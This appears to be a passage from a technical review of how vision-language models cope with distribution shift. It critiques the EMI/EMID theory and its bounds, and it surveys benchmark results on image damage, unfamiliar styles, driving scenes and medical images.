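EMID is 0.611 − 0.199, or about 0.41. The largest possible value here is ln 2, for a model that falls from perfect answers to pure guessing. EMID is more sensitive to lost accuracy near 100% than near chance. Losing the first 5 points, from 100% to 95%, adds 0.199, while losing the last 20, from 70% to 50%, adds only 0.082.

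The assumption of random errors matters a great deal, because many systems always give the same answer to the same query. For these systems, no uncertainty about the answer remains once the query is known, so zero replaces h(a). If such a model still says "yes" half the time, its EMI is 0 whatever its accuracy, because EMI reflects how strongly answers depend on queries, and a consistent mistake depends on the query as much as a correct answer does.

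### The link to win rate

EMI contains no judge and no comparison of one answer with another, so Oh and colleagues have to show that it tracks quality. They use the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which a judge assigns each answer a reward r, and the log-odds that the judge prefers the model's answer equal the difference between its reward and that of the reference. Call the average of this difference over all questions PM, for preference model. Lemma 4.3 takes as the reward r(x, y) = ln p(y | x), the log-probability that the reference distribution gives to the answer. If the average divergence D_KL of the model's answers from the reference distribution is at most δ, then

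|EMI − PM| ≤ δ + 4.4 δ^(1/8)

The proof relies on the identity EMI = PM + D_KL + [H(model's answers) − H(reference answers)]. When the two entropies are equal, EMI exceeds PM by D_KL, which measures how far the model's answers diverge from the reference answers, so EMI overstates the model's quality more as the model gets worse.

The extreme case is a model that always gives the opposite of the right answer. If the references are always right, its EMI is 0, the same as for a perfect model. The lemma does not apply there because the reward of a wrong answer would be ln 0, which is minus infinity. The numbers are finite if the references are right 99% of the time. The reward for the opposite answer is then ln 0.01, and PM is −4.55, which means the model does far worse than the references. Yet its EMI is +0.06, slightly above the 0 that the references score against themselves. The difference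 of 4.61 between EMI and PM is the divergence between model and reference.

A distribution shift can produce this case. Suppose a model is asked, as in the first section, whether a car is on the correct side of the road, and half the photographs show it on the left. A model tuned on Texan examples has learned the Texas rule perfectly, but that rule gives the wrong answer every time in Leeds. Its accuracy drops from 100% to zero. Its EMI is 0 in both places, however, so the loss as measured by EMID is also 0.

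The lemma excludes such cases by requiring a very small δ. On yes/no questions, EMI ranges from 0 for guessing to ln 2 for perfect answers, and the gap the lemma allows is smaller than that whole range only when δ is under about 0.0000004. The model with 95% accuracy, compared with the 99% references, has a δ of 0.04. At that δ the lemma allows a gap of 3.0, while the real gap is 0.04.

Theorem 4.4 is meant to justify the small δ. If some setting of the model's weights comes within ε of the reference distribution, and if no answer is too improbable, then the weights that minimise the tuning loss satisfy the lemma. But δ in this theorem contains another eighth root, 4.4 ε^(1/8), so a δ of 0.0000004 would need an ε of around 10⁻⁵⁷. The theorem also concerns the optimum over P, the tuning data, and gives no reason to think that the model stays close to the references on Q, where an evaluator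 would want to use EMI.

PM is only a proxy for the win rate. If the model's answer is ahead by 0.1 on nine questions and behind by 5 on the tenth, the win rate is 90% but the average difference is −0.41. Oh and colleagues argue that PM rises and falls with the quantity used to train reward models, but their formula holds for a single question and need not hold for averages over many. EMI may still agree with a judge in practice, but experiments have to show that.

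### The bound, term by term

Theorem 4.5 covers what Oh and colleagues call the simplified scenario, where the right answer to a given query is the same under P and Q, and so are the probabilities of each image given the question and of each question given the image. Then

EMID ≤ Ĥ [√D_JS(images) + √D_JS(questions)] + 8 Δ^(1/4)

Theorem 4.6 drops these conditions and adds three terms:

EMID ≤ the same sum + Ĥ [√D̄_JS(questions | images) + √D̄_JS(images | questions)] + 4 × average of D_JS^(1/4)(answers | query)

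Each D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and Q for the item in brackets. The bar marks the sum of two averages of the conditional divergence, one over P and one over Q. The average in the last term is over queries from P.

| Term | What it measures | When it is large |
|---|---|---|
| Ĥ | The uncertainty of the reference answer plus that of the model's answer, for the query where this sum is highest | "Describe this scene", which has many acceptable replies |
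| √D_JS(images) | How far the images have moved | Photographs give way to X-rays |
| √D_JS(questions) | How far the questions have moved | English gives way to Korean |
| 8 Δ^(1/4) | How far the model's overall mix of answers differs from the references' mix; Δ adds the limits on this divergence for P and Q | The model says "yes" too often |
| The two D̄_JS terms | Changes in which images and questions go together | People ask about a dog in photographs of empty sofas |
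| Last term | Changes in the right answer to the same query | The car on the left in Texas and in Leeds |

The proof splits EMID into differences between entropies. One is the difference between P and Q in how uncertain the reference answers are given the query, and another is the same difference for the model's answers. Each uncertainty is an average over queries of a quantity between zero and some maximum, so it can change by at most that maximum times √(2 D_JS) when the queries move from P to Q. The two maxima add up to Ĥ. The remaining terms are the gaps, under P and under Q, between the entropy of all the model's answers and the entropy of all the reference answers. The proof bounds these terms together by 8 Δ^(1/4).

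Theorem 4.5 does not cover a shift in the images alone, although Oh and colleagues say that it does, as a special case. The theorem requires the probability of each image given the question to stay the same. Suppose people ask "What is in this picture?" about kitchens under P and about X-rays under Q. The questions have not changed, so if that probability had not changed either, the images would have the same distribution under P and Q. An image-only shift therefore has to change how images are paired with questions, and it needs Theorem 4.6. The same argument excludes text-only shifts from Theorem 4.5. The theorem does cover cases where images and questions come in separate pools, such as everyday photographs with everyday questions and X-rays with medical ones, and only the proportions of the pools change.

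### How loose the bound is

The two pools are a fair test of the formula. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on every question about an everyday photograph and 70% of the time on every question about an X-ray, with random, balanced errors as before. The tuning data contain no X-rays, and X-rays make up 10% of what users send. The divergence is then 0.036 each for the images and the questions. Its square root is 0.19, Ĥ is 0.611, and Δ is 0. The bound is 0.23, while the real EMID is 0.04. If users send only X-rays, the bound is 1.02 and the real EMID is 0.41. No EMID here can exceed 0.693, so the bound of 1.02 gives the hospital no information.

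This calculation understates the bound because it sets the residual term, 8 Δ^(1/4), to zero. On balanced yes/no questions, that term alone exceeds ln 2, the largest possible loss, unless Δ is below about 0.00006. If a model says "yes" to 52% of the unfamiliar questions, where 50% would be right, Δ is 0.0002 and the residual term is 0.95. At 60%, the term is 2.1, three times the largest possible loss. LLaVA's bias toward "yes" was probably at least that large. Because the fourth root greatly enlarges small values of Δ, the term does little to distinguish a slight bias from a serious one.

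Oh and colleagues also give a version that replaces Δ with the model's average error on P and on Q. They describe it as looser but easier to interpret. With accuracies of 95% and 70%, its residual term is 7.3, more than ten times the largest possible loss.

The residual term has a more basic fault, because it depends on a lemma in the paper's appendix that is false when there are many possible answers. The lemma states that the entropies of two distributions differ by at most 4 D_JS^(1/4), which is never more than 3.65 because D_JS never exceeds ln 2. But a constant answer has entropy 0 and 40 equally likely answers have entropy ln 40, or 3.69, so they differ by more than the lemma allows. A correct version would need a factor that grows with the number of possible answers, which the published proof lacks.

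The theorem can fail as a result. Suppose each everyday query has one right answer and the model always gives it. Each unfamiliar query also has one right answer, drawn uniformly from 2,000 possibilities, but the model replies "I cannot tell" to all of them. The model's EMID is ln 2,000, or 7.6. Ĥ is 0 because the query determines both the right answer and the model's reply, and Δ is ln 2, so the bound is 7.3, which is smaller than the EMID it is supposed to limit. Free text allows far more than 2,000 answers, and a model could realistically fall back on one stock reply for unfamiliar material.

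Oh and colleagues later used EMID to justify Vittle, a training method they derived from a different principle, the information bottleneck, which favours keeping only the input information that the answer needs. Their restated bound avoids the faulty step by leaving the entropy gaps as they are. With 2,000 answers, the entropy gap on Q is 7.6, which equals the loss. The restated bound measures the shift in the model's internal vectors instead of in the raw images and questions, and adds a term for input differences that the vectors do not capture. It still requires fixed pairings, now between the image and text vectors.

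Bounds of this kind often become uninformative when the mismatch is large. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) derives a different bound, on the information a decoder can extract from representations it does not match. Under a large mismatch, this bound exceeds the highest value the quantity can take, and the paper concludes that the theory can then predict the collapse but not how much information survives it. Restricting the calculation to the region the representations occupy reduces one multiplier from about e^150 to about e^7, which is still over 1,000.

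### Sixty-one shifts from 150 questions

A loose bound could still rank shifts from mild to severe, and Oh and colleagues mostly tested whether it does. They ran experiments on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, each in 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions. They used the 90 questions of LLaVA-Bench COCO as in-distribution data and produced two families of shifts.

The synthetic shifts come from blurring the photographs or overlaying frost, at three strengths each, and from altering the questions with typing errors or synonyms, at two strengths each. Counting the originals, there are seven versions of the images and five of the questions. These make 35 combinations, or 34 shifts after excluding the unchanged one. The natural shifts use LLaVA-Bench Wild, a set of 60 questions about memes, paintings and other varied images, split into three grades by distance from COCO. GPT-4 translated the questions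 into German, Chinese, Korean, Greek, Arabic and Hindi. With the COCO images and English included, there are four image sets and seven languages, which give 27 shifts after excluding the original combination.

Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for free text and photographs, so the team estimated it. CLIP turned each image into a vector, a multilingual text encoder did the same for questions and answers, and the query's vector was the average of its image and question vectors. A small network then learned to predict the answer's vector from the query's. The estimator, CLUB, has the form

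estimate = average of ln q(own answer | query) − average of ln q(any answer | query)

where q is the network's probability. The estimate is high if a query predicts its own answer much better than it predicts the answers to other queries. This softens the problem of consistent mistakes. Similar queries have similar vectors, so errors scattered among them make the answers harder to predict and lower the estimate. It should help less with systematic errors, such as the reversed rule in Leeds, because a network can learn those as easily as correct answers.

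The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between EMI and the win rate, and the Pearson linear correlation between EMID and the bound in Theorem 4.5.

| Model | EMI and win rate, synthetic | EMI and win rate, natural | EMID and bound, synthetic | EMID and bound, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
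| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| All four together | – | – | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The paper appears to mislabel its LLaVA-NeXT results for the bound as LLaVA-1.5. All the correlations are statistically significant. A linear fit on the bound explains about 56% of the variance in EMID on synthetic shifts and 32% on natural ones. Computing the residual term requires reference answers, which the hospital would not have until its radiologists had written some. Without that term, the correlation was still moderate.

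These correlations support the claim that estimated divergence and estimated loss tend to rise together. Some correlation was expected, since blurring an image more strongly increases both. The correlations do not test whether the bound holds, because dividing every bound by ten would leave the Pearson correlation unchanged, even though the smaller bounds might fall below the losses they are supposed to limit.

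At least ten of the 34 synthetic shifts also don't meet the conditions of Theorem 4.5, the theorem under test, because six change only the images and four change only the questions. The correlations for these shifts may help assess divergence as a predictor, but they can't confirm the theorem.

### How far to trust the correlations

There is less evidence here than the number of shifts implies, because all 34 synthetic shifts reuse the same 90 questions and photographs, and the 27 natural ones draw on 150 questions. If LLaVA answers a question about a photograph badly, it will probably also do so when frost or blur is added to the photograph or the question is translated into Greek. The significance tests treat every shift as a separate observation, so the reported p-values are too low. If the three grades of LLaVA-Bench Wild are equal in size, each holds only 20 questions, and a win rate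 based on 20 questions has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. This noise may partly explain why the correlation is weaker on natural shifts.

LLaVA-Bench Wild also has its own, deliberately challenging questions, so even in English, a drop in win rate from COCO to Wild cannot be attributed to the images alone.

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and also judged the models. EMI therefore subtracts the mutual information between the queries and GPT-4's answers, and a correct answer that differs from GPT-4's can score poorly on both EMI and the win rate. This shared dependence on GPT-4 may explain some of the agreement between the two measures.

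The judge and the reference writer worked from captions. Blurring a photograph does not change its caption, so a reference answer can describe details that are no longer visible. An answer that the picture is too blurred to read would probably lose to the reference, and so would a wrong guess, although the two are very different for safe use. Captions also omit much of what photographs show, so the judge may treat a correct detail as made up.

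The choice of estimator affects the results. The team repeated the comparison of EMI and win rate on natural shifts with four estimators of mutual information and three ways of producing the vectors, for each of the four models. The 48 correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.91, and five were not significant. With vectors from a multimodal model that encodes image and question together, CLUB gave correlations of 0.82 to 0.91, well above those from the default set-up. For EMID and its bound, 24 combinations gave correlations from 0.27 to 0.66, all positive, which gives the theory some support. But CLUB estimates an upper bound on mutual information, and EMI is the difference between two such estimates, so their errors may not cancel.

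Speed is the strongest practical argument for EMI. Scoring the four models on the 90 COCO questions took about 15 seconds, compared with 2,008 seconds for a GPT-4o judge. Training the estimator took another 663 seconds, which reduces the speedup from 138-fold to about threefold for a single dataset, but a team can reuse the estimator across the datasets it was trained on. EMI still requires reference answers because it subtracts their mutual information.

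Oh and colleagues acknowledge that EMI measures only how relevant an answer is to the query and misses other qualities of a good reply. They also say that they simulated only simple shifts, not complex ones driven by spurious correlations, which Theorem 4.6 may cover. Their experiments test only Theorem 4.5. If a model had learned to use a car's size in place of its colour, for example, its answers would still depend closely on the photographs after the shift, and EMI might register little loss. These gaps matter because Oh and colleagues recommend the framework, in a summary for lay readers, for evaluating models in safety-critical applications.

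### A test on role-playing models

The most direct outside check comes from text-only models. In *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that speak as a given character, such as a historical figure. They tuned eleven language models on about 5,000 conversations and tested each under eleven shifts. These changed the user's language and culture, replaced real characters with fictional ones, or recombined familiar dialogues into new ones. The team averaged scores from three language models to reduce the effect of any one judge's bias.

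Across the 121 pairs of model and shift, plain EMI and EMID correlated only weakly with the judges' scores. Li and colleagues attribute this to the mixed input, which combines a user profile, a character description and a dialogue, and makes the probability of a reply hard to estimate. In their remedy, R-EMID, a language model first writes out what a good reply would need, and the estimator uses this text along with the input. With this added step, the correlations with the judges' scores became strong.

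The result shows that agreement with a judge depends on the estimator and has to be checked again for each new kind of input. It does not show that EMI fails for vision-language models, since the inputs and the estimator differ. The improved measure also benefits from the references, because the model that writes the extra text is rewarded during training for making the reference reply more probable, and so learns what that particular set of replies looks like.

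The upper bound on R-EMID has the same form, with one divergence term each for user, character and dialogue. According to that bound, changes in the user carry the greatest risk, and Chinese-speaking users are the worst case. Li and colleagues keep the residual term 8 Δ^(1/4), which still lacks the factor for the number of possible answers. They concede that the bound "is not quite tight in theory".

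## Changes in the image: damage, unfamiliar styles and specialised fields

The theoretical limits are too loose to give a hospital a usable figure, so estimates of how much a visual shift reduces performance have to come from tests. These tests cover three kinds of change. Damage such as blur, noise or frost degrades a familiar picture. A change of style or setting replaces the everyday photograph with a sketch, a satellite picture or a night-time shot from a camera trap (an automatic wildlife camera). Specialised fields such as medicine and chemistry involve images that are rare in everyday collections and questions that usually need expert knowledge.

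A model's score can fall because the image no longer contains the answer or because the model handles unfamiliar material badly, and these problems need different remedies. A steady score does not necessarily mean the model can handle the change, since a model that answers from the question alone will score the same when the image gets worse.

### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

*On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, February 2024) tested fourteen models on twenty public datasets without training them on any of the tasks. The models had to name the category of each image. The table gives accuracy in percent for ten of the datasets. Its last two columns are for CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA, used on its own. In the first of these, CLIP picks the category name that best matches the image. In the second, a linear probe,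 a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, predicts the category from CLIP's features.

| Dataset | Images | Categories | LLaVA | GPT-4V | Gemini | CLIP, matching names | CLIP, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 98.0 | 96.9 | 98.7 | 97.7 | – |
| DomainNet | Everyday objects in six styles | 345 | 48.0 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 76.7 | – |
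| Terra Incognita | Camera traps | 10 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 66.8 | 13.3 | – |
| iWildCam | Camera traps | 206 | 5.4 | 52.3 | 68.2 | 29.6 | – |
| FMoW | Satellite pictures | 62 | 14.8 | 22.0 | 26.8 | 21.1 | 100.0 |
| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | 7 | 36.3 | 53.0 | 41.0 | 21.9 | 84.0 |
| NIH-Chest | Chest X-rays | 15 | 8.9 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 74.0 |
| CT-XCOV | Lung scans, COVID or not | 2 | 50.9 | 43.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 83.0 |
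| Camelyon17 | Tissue, tumour or not | 2 | 50.8 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 50.2 | – |
| DrugOOD (one of four versions) | Molecules, active or not | 2 | 62.3 | 42.1 | 52.2 | 29.2 | 76.0 |

Nine of the fourteen models scored above 96% on PACS, so they lost very little accuracy when moving from photographs to cartoons and sketches. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training data already included these styles. That is likely, because the web has many drawings of dogs and guitars. PACS differs greatly from the COCO photographs used in instruction tuning, but it probably resembles some of the models' pre-training data.

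The camera-trap results depend heavily on the list of categories. LLaVA identified 66.8% of the animals in Terra Incognita but only 5.4% in iWildCam, although both sets contain pictures from automatic cameras, with animals half out of the frame or lit by a flash. An unfamiliar setting would have lowered its accuracy on both, so iWildCam's long list of species probably caused most of the drop. The list's length is not the only reason, since LLaVA scored 48.0% on DomainNet, which has 345 categories of everyday objects. Gemini scored about the same on the two camera-trap sets.

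No model reached 27% accuracy on satellite pictures. That is poor, but guessing among 62 kinds of land use would give under 2%, so the models recognised something. Zhang and colleagues describe the medical and molecular results as nearly random for every model. This is fair for tissue slides, lung scans and chest X-rays, but less accurate for HAM10000, where GPT-4V scored 53.0%, well above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven diseases. However, about two-thirds of the images in HAM10000 show the same harmless kind of mole. If the test sample had the same proportions, a model that always gave that answer would have beaten GPT-4V.

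Some of the lowest scores have causes other than poor vision. Kosmos-2, one of the smaller models, scored exactly 0% on seven of the nine medical and molecular sets, five of which offered only two options. Guessing would get about half of those right, so Kosmos-2 must have given replies that could not be scored properly. The number of options also affects scores. Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-4V scored 69.2% on a simplified version of the X-ray test with two balanced groups of categories, compared with 5.7% on the original version.

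### Three suspected causes

Zhang and colleagues considered three explanations for the failures in medicine and chemistry. The model might misinterpret the specialised terms in the question, or its encoder might fail to extract the relevant details from the image. The third possibility, which they call mapping deficiency, is that both steps succeed but the model has never learned to connect their results. For example, it might extract the visual features of a melanoma and interpret the word "melanoma" correctly, but not link the two.

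To test the first explanation, they wrote longer prompts that described the field, the expertise required and the typical appearance of each category. Averaged over the nine datasets, the longer prompts raised Gemini's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, lowered LLaVA's by 4.6 and lowered GPT-4V's by 18.5. The team concluded that misunderstanding is unlikely to be a major cause. However, the effect varied widely between datasets. LLaVA rose from 36.3% to 62.1% on skin lesions, and GPT-4V fell to 2.3% on one of the two-option molecule sets, where guessing gives 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that the longer prompt made GPT-4V decline to answer or answer in the wrong form. The experiment therefore changed both the information available to the model and the way it replied, so it is only weak evidence against the first explanation.

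The linear probe tested the second explanation. If a simple classifier can diagnose skin diseases from CLIP's features, those features must contain information about the diseases. The probe reached 84.0% on skin lesions and 74.0% on chest X-rays, far above any of the complete models. Most newer models have better encoders than CLIP, so Zhang and colleagues argue that the encoder is unlikely to be the bottleneck, which leaves the mapping as the most likely cause.

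### Is the probe a fair comparison?

The probe had learned from labelled images of the task on which Zhang and colleagues tested it, and none of the models had, so comparing their scores as rival systems is unfair. A higher score for the probe does not by itself show that the models have poor vision or fail to connect images with words, since they may simply not have been taught the task.

The probe is more useful as a test of what the features contain, but it has limits. A classifier trained on the target data also learns how common each category is, which by itself could take it to about 67% on HAM10000. It can also exploit shortcuts. If the COVID scans came from one hospital and the healthy ones from another, the probe could score highly by recognising the scanner. Its 100.0% on satellite pictures is hard to believe for 62 kinds of land use, and suggests that the test was easier than the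 one the models took or that training and test images overlapped. The probe experiment also did not include Camelyon17, on which every model did no better than guessing.

CLIP's name matching is a fairer comparison, because it uses no labels from the target data. On DomainNet, CLIP scored 76.7% and LLaVA 48.0%, although LLaVA's encoder is a version of CLIP. The encoder had captured the object and could match it to the right name, but LLaVA's answer was often wrong, which is good evidence of a loss somewhere after the encoder. CLIP's task was easier, though, because it only had to rank the names, while LLaVA had to write one out. On medical images, CLIP failed at matching too, scoring 21.9% on skin lesions and 5.0% on X-rays. If the probe's results there are sound, the visual information was present but pre-training had not linked it to disease names.

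A missing link of this kind results from unfamiliarity, and training could supply it. Zhang and colleagues found that a few worked examples in the prompt raised several of the medical scores, which fits this reading. When they compared CLIP encoders of different sizes on five of the everyday datasets, the larger ones were not consistently better and did worse on two.

### A decoder built for text

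A more general version of the mapping argument comes from *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*. In communication theory, a mismatched decoder is a receiver designed for one kind of signal that receives another. The language model in a vision-language model is in a similar position, because most of its training was on text and it now has to process vectors that come from images. On this account, visual details survive inside the model, but the language part can extract only those that vary in the same directions as text does. The gap is

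information in the internal vectors − information the trained decoder can extract

The main experiment on images uses two models from the Prismatic family with the same language model, connector and training. They differ only in the encoder. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from images with captions, while DINOv2 learned from images alone. For each direction in which the image vectors vary, the study computes

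ρ = variance of text vectors along the direction ÷ variance of image vectors along it

A ρ near 1 means that the language model was trained on this kind of variation in text. The study labels a direction image-specific if ρ is below 0.5. In the DINOv2 model, 53 such directions hold 71% of the variation. Removing them lowered the language model's loss by 11.1%, even though it discards most of what distinguishes one image from another. The visual information did reach the last layer of the same model, where a probe could tell 69 kinds of objects apart with 79.2% accuracy, against 1.4% for guessing.

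The control conditions weaken the argument. Removing 53 directions chosen at random also lowered the loss, by 5.1%, so nearly half of the effect might come from removing variation of any kind. Removing the 47 text-like directions made no detectable difference, but if the account were right it should have raised the loss, because those are the directions the language model is supposed to be able to use.

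With SigLIP, removing image-specific directions changed the loss by only 0.5%, and in LLaVA the information the probes measured grew slightly as it passed through the language model. This study found little trapped information for encoders trained on captions, which are common in vision-language models. It argues that these encoders instead discard texture and spatial layout earlier. If so, the encoder would be partly at fault, though Zhang and colleagues considered it the less likely source.

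The clearest demonstration of the idea comes from speech. One audio model correctly named a speaker's emotion 17.3% of the time, about what guessing among six options would give, although a probe recovered it in 55.7% of cases. After training on emotion labels, the model reached 61.8%, while the probe improved by only 7.5 points, so training had mostly taught the model to use information it already held. Nobody has published the same before-and-after test for LLaVA on X-rays. The vision experiments used COCO photographs, so they concern the mismatch between images and text and do not measure the effect of changes in the images themselves.

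### Damage that removes information and damage that does not

With damaged images, one can at least state exactly what has to be separated. Suppose that the best possible reader would answer 98% of a set of questions correctly from clean pictures and 83% from blurred ones, and that a model scores 90% and 60%. The model has lost 30 points. Of these, 15 are the fault of the blur, because no reader could avoid them. The other 15 arise because the model falls further short of the best reader on blurred pictures (23 points) than on clean ones (8 points). In general,

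model's loss = best reader's loss + (model's shortfall on damaged images − its shortfall on clean images)

Better training could change only the part in brackets. Nobody knows the best reader's score. One way to approach it is to test people on the same images. Another is to change the image in a way that can be undone exactly, so that no information is lost.

The largest recent test of damage, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), includes several changes of the second sort. It applied 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three strengths, to the images of two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which has professional exam questions. It tested eleven open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Its main results are averages over nine of them.

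The team also ran every model without images as a baseline. The visual gain is the accuracy with clean images minus the accuracy without any. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on MMBench with clean images and 42.0% without, a visual gain of 48.2 points. At worst, damage to the images lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points, or 63% of that gain. The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a small loss on MMMU-Pro's exam questions does not prove that a model handles damaged images well.

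| Change to the image | Information lost? | Average loss on MMBench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong darkening | Some | 1.6 |
| Colour channels swapped | None | 3.2 |
| Conversion to grey | Colour | 3.2 |
| Mirrored left to right | None | 6.9 |
| Weak glass blur (nearby pixels change places) | A little | 8.1 |
| Colours inverted, as in a photographic negative | None | 10.1 |
| Turned upside down by a vertical flip | None | 10.3 |

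Most mild damage had little effect. Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of the weak alterations lowered the MMBench score by at most one point. A few changes that leave the picture's content intact lowered scores much more. Vertical flipping did more harm than 39 of the 42 strongest forms of graded damage. Flipping the picture back restores it exactly, so the loss cannot come from missing information.

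The 10-point drop is an upper limit on the effect of unfamiliarity for these two changes, because Saxena and colleagues kept the original reference answers. Inverting the colours makes a red bus blue-green, so a model that correctly reports the colour it sees is marked wrong. Flipping the image similarly reverses "above" and "below".

Glass blur avoids most of that problem because it barely changes colours and positions. On both benchmarks, its weakest setting did more harm on average than its strongest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if lost information were the main cause. Saxena and colleagues suspect the cause is the way encoders cut an image into small squares. Scrambling pixels within a square could produce patterns unlike anything in training, while darkening keeps the local structure. They did not test this explanation. It would also account for the largest losses,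 which came from resampling and elastic distortion and reached 34 points for some models, although changes that strong must also destroy some detail.

The team goes too far in calling two kinds of damage truly adversarial because they pushed Qwen3-VL-4B's score on MMMU-Pro below its score without an image. The worst damage lowered the score by 7.4 points, while the undamaged image had raised it by 7.1. On 532 questions, that 0.3-point difference amounts to one or two answers.

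*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Bao and colleagues on CLIP, in which the vectors of different images drew closer together as damage increased. When a blurred dog and a blurred fox have nearly the same vector, the language model has little information to tell them apart. Some of the loss may be recoverable. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) changed the training of a LLaVA-style model and tested it on moderately damaged images from five benchmarks. Scores rose by 1.2 to 2.8 points on the four that report percentages. The test images were the same before and after the change, so they already contained the information needed for the extra correct answers. But the gain would have to exceed any improvement on clean images to show that the new training helps with damage in particular.

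### Driving scenes, with and without the road

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing comparison with people. It introduces DriveBench, a test of driving questions built from street scenes in the nuScenes collection, which OODBench also uses. The questions cover perception (is that car turning?), prediction, planning and the behaviour of the user's own car. The team applied fifteen kinds of damage to the pictures, including fog, rain, darkness, water on the lens and camera failure, and in a further condition replaced them with black ones. The team tested twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier, including two trained specially for driving.

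Image damage lowered people's grades but barely changed those of most models. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 100. People's average grade fell from 47.7 to 38.3 on perception and from 69.5 to 54.1 on behaviour, while GPT-4o's fell from 35.4 to 35.3 and from 45.4 to 44.3. The human grades are low partly because the grader gave higher grades to answers with written explanations, and the participants gave none. Their accuracy on the perception questions with clean images was 93.3%.

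Human scores fell on the damaged images, which confirms that the damage removed useful information. A model that relied on the images should have scored lower too. The results with black images explain why so many models' scores did not fall.

| Model | Perception, clean images (%) | Perception, black images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
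| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

GPT-4o answered driving questions as well without images of the road as with them. Guessing among the three options would give about 33% accuracy, so the model must have used the text to get the rest of its correct answers. The questions state which camera recorded an object and where in the frame it is, which helps because a car straight ahead is usually going straight. In the original data, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the behaviour questions. Xie and colleagues balanced the options for their benchmark, but the clues in the wording remained.

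The models whose scores dropped in the last column may have behaved better than those whose scores did not. Scores of 23.5% and 17.5% are well below guessing, and a likely reason is that the model declined to answer some questions because the picture was black. Refusing is the right response in that case, but accuracy counts it as an error.

Xie and colleagues then looked for signs of doubt. When they mentioned the damage in the question, for instance by asking about objects "in the snowy day", most models became less accurate. LLaVA-NeXT lost about 20 points on average, and GPT-4o lost up to 14 depending on the damage. Many of these points were lost because the models replied that the image did not allow an answer. When asked directly what was wrong with a picture, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 chose the right kind of weather 69.7% of the time, yet it still answered "going ahead" in every condition.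 The models could often detect the damage but seldom took it into account unless prompted, and a driving system cannot rely on a passenger to prompt it.

One weakness of the experiment is that naming the snow may itself encourage a cautious reply, even where the object is plainly visible. GPT-4o, for example, correctly described a bus and a pedestrian in a dark scene. The team also preferred questions that GPT-4o could answer from a single frame, which favours that model. DriveBench does not test a working driving system, which would use video and other sensors. It does show that steady scores on damaged images are evidence of robustness only if the same model does much worse without any image.

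### Medical images: new scanners, new patients

The same caution applies to a reassuring result in medicine. In *SURE-VQA*, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024) used four methods to fine-tune LLaVA 1.6 and its medical version, LLaVA-Med 1.5, on one part of a medical dataset, then tested them on another. Some shifts were drastic, such as training on CT and MRI scans and testing on X-rays, or training on hands, chests and heads and testing on legs. Others changed only the patients. The models were trained on chest X-rays of men and tested on those of women, trained on white patients and tested on others, or trained on people over 60 and tested on people under 40. The researchers measured relative robustness, which is the accuracy on the new data divided by the accuracy on the familiar data.

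Performance did not drop when the patients changed, and relative robustness was slightly above 100%. But even for patients like those in training, the models answered only 61% of the closed questions about these X-rays correctly, and versions trained without images were just 11 points worse. On up to a quarter of the questions, the version without images gave the better answer. Changing the patients has little effect on a model that barely uses the X-ray. Kahl and colleagues doubt that the result would hold for a more accurate model, and it should not reassure a clinic that treats younger patients.

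Accuracy had further to fall where the models did use the images. On SLAKE, a dataset of scans from several body regions, images added about 33 points. LoRA, the fine-tuning method that did best on familiar data, kept only 48% of its accuracy on closed questions under shift, so an accuracy of 86% would fall to about 41%. This figure averages the effects of a move to X-rays and a change in the type of question, so it doesn't measure visual shift alone. In a smaller experiment on the same dataset, both of these shifts reduced accuracy more than moderate blur, noise and brightness changes did. Tests on damaged images are easy to run, but they can make a model seem safer than it is. All the chest X-rays came from a single hospital in Boston, so the study doesn't show how a change of hospital would affect accuracy.

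*MedFM-Robust* (2026) tests newer models and similarly finds that those that rely more on the image lose more accuracy when it is damaged. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean medical images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points when the images were damaged, which put it below the models it had led. GPT-4o-mini, which started at 50.0%, and the medical models each lost less than 8 points. Fine-tuning did not prevent such losses. MedGemma, a medical model fine-tuned to mark the location of a finding, fell from 65.4% to 22.3% when the images were damaged.

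Reordering the images removes no information, but it still changed the answers of more recent systems. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on whether a lesion in a series of MRI images was on the left, the right or both sides.

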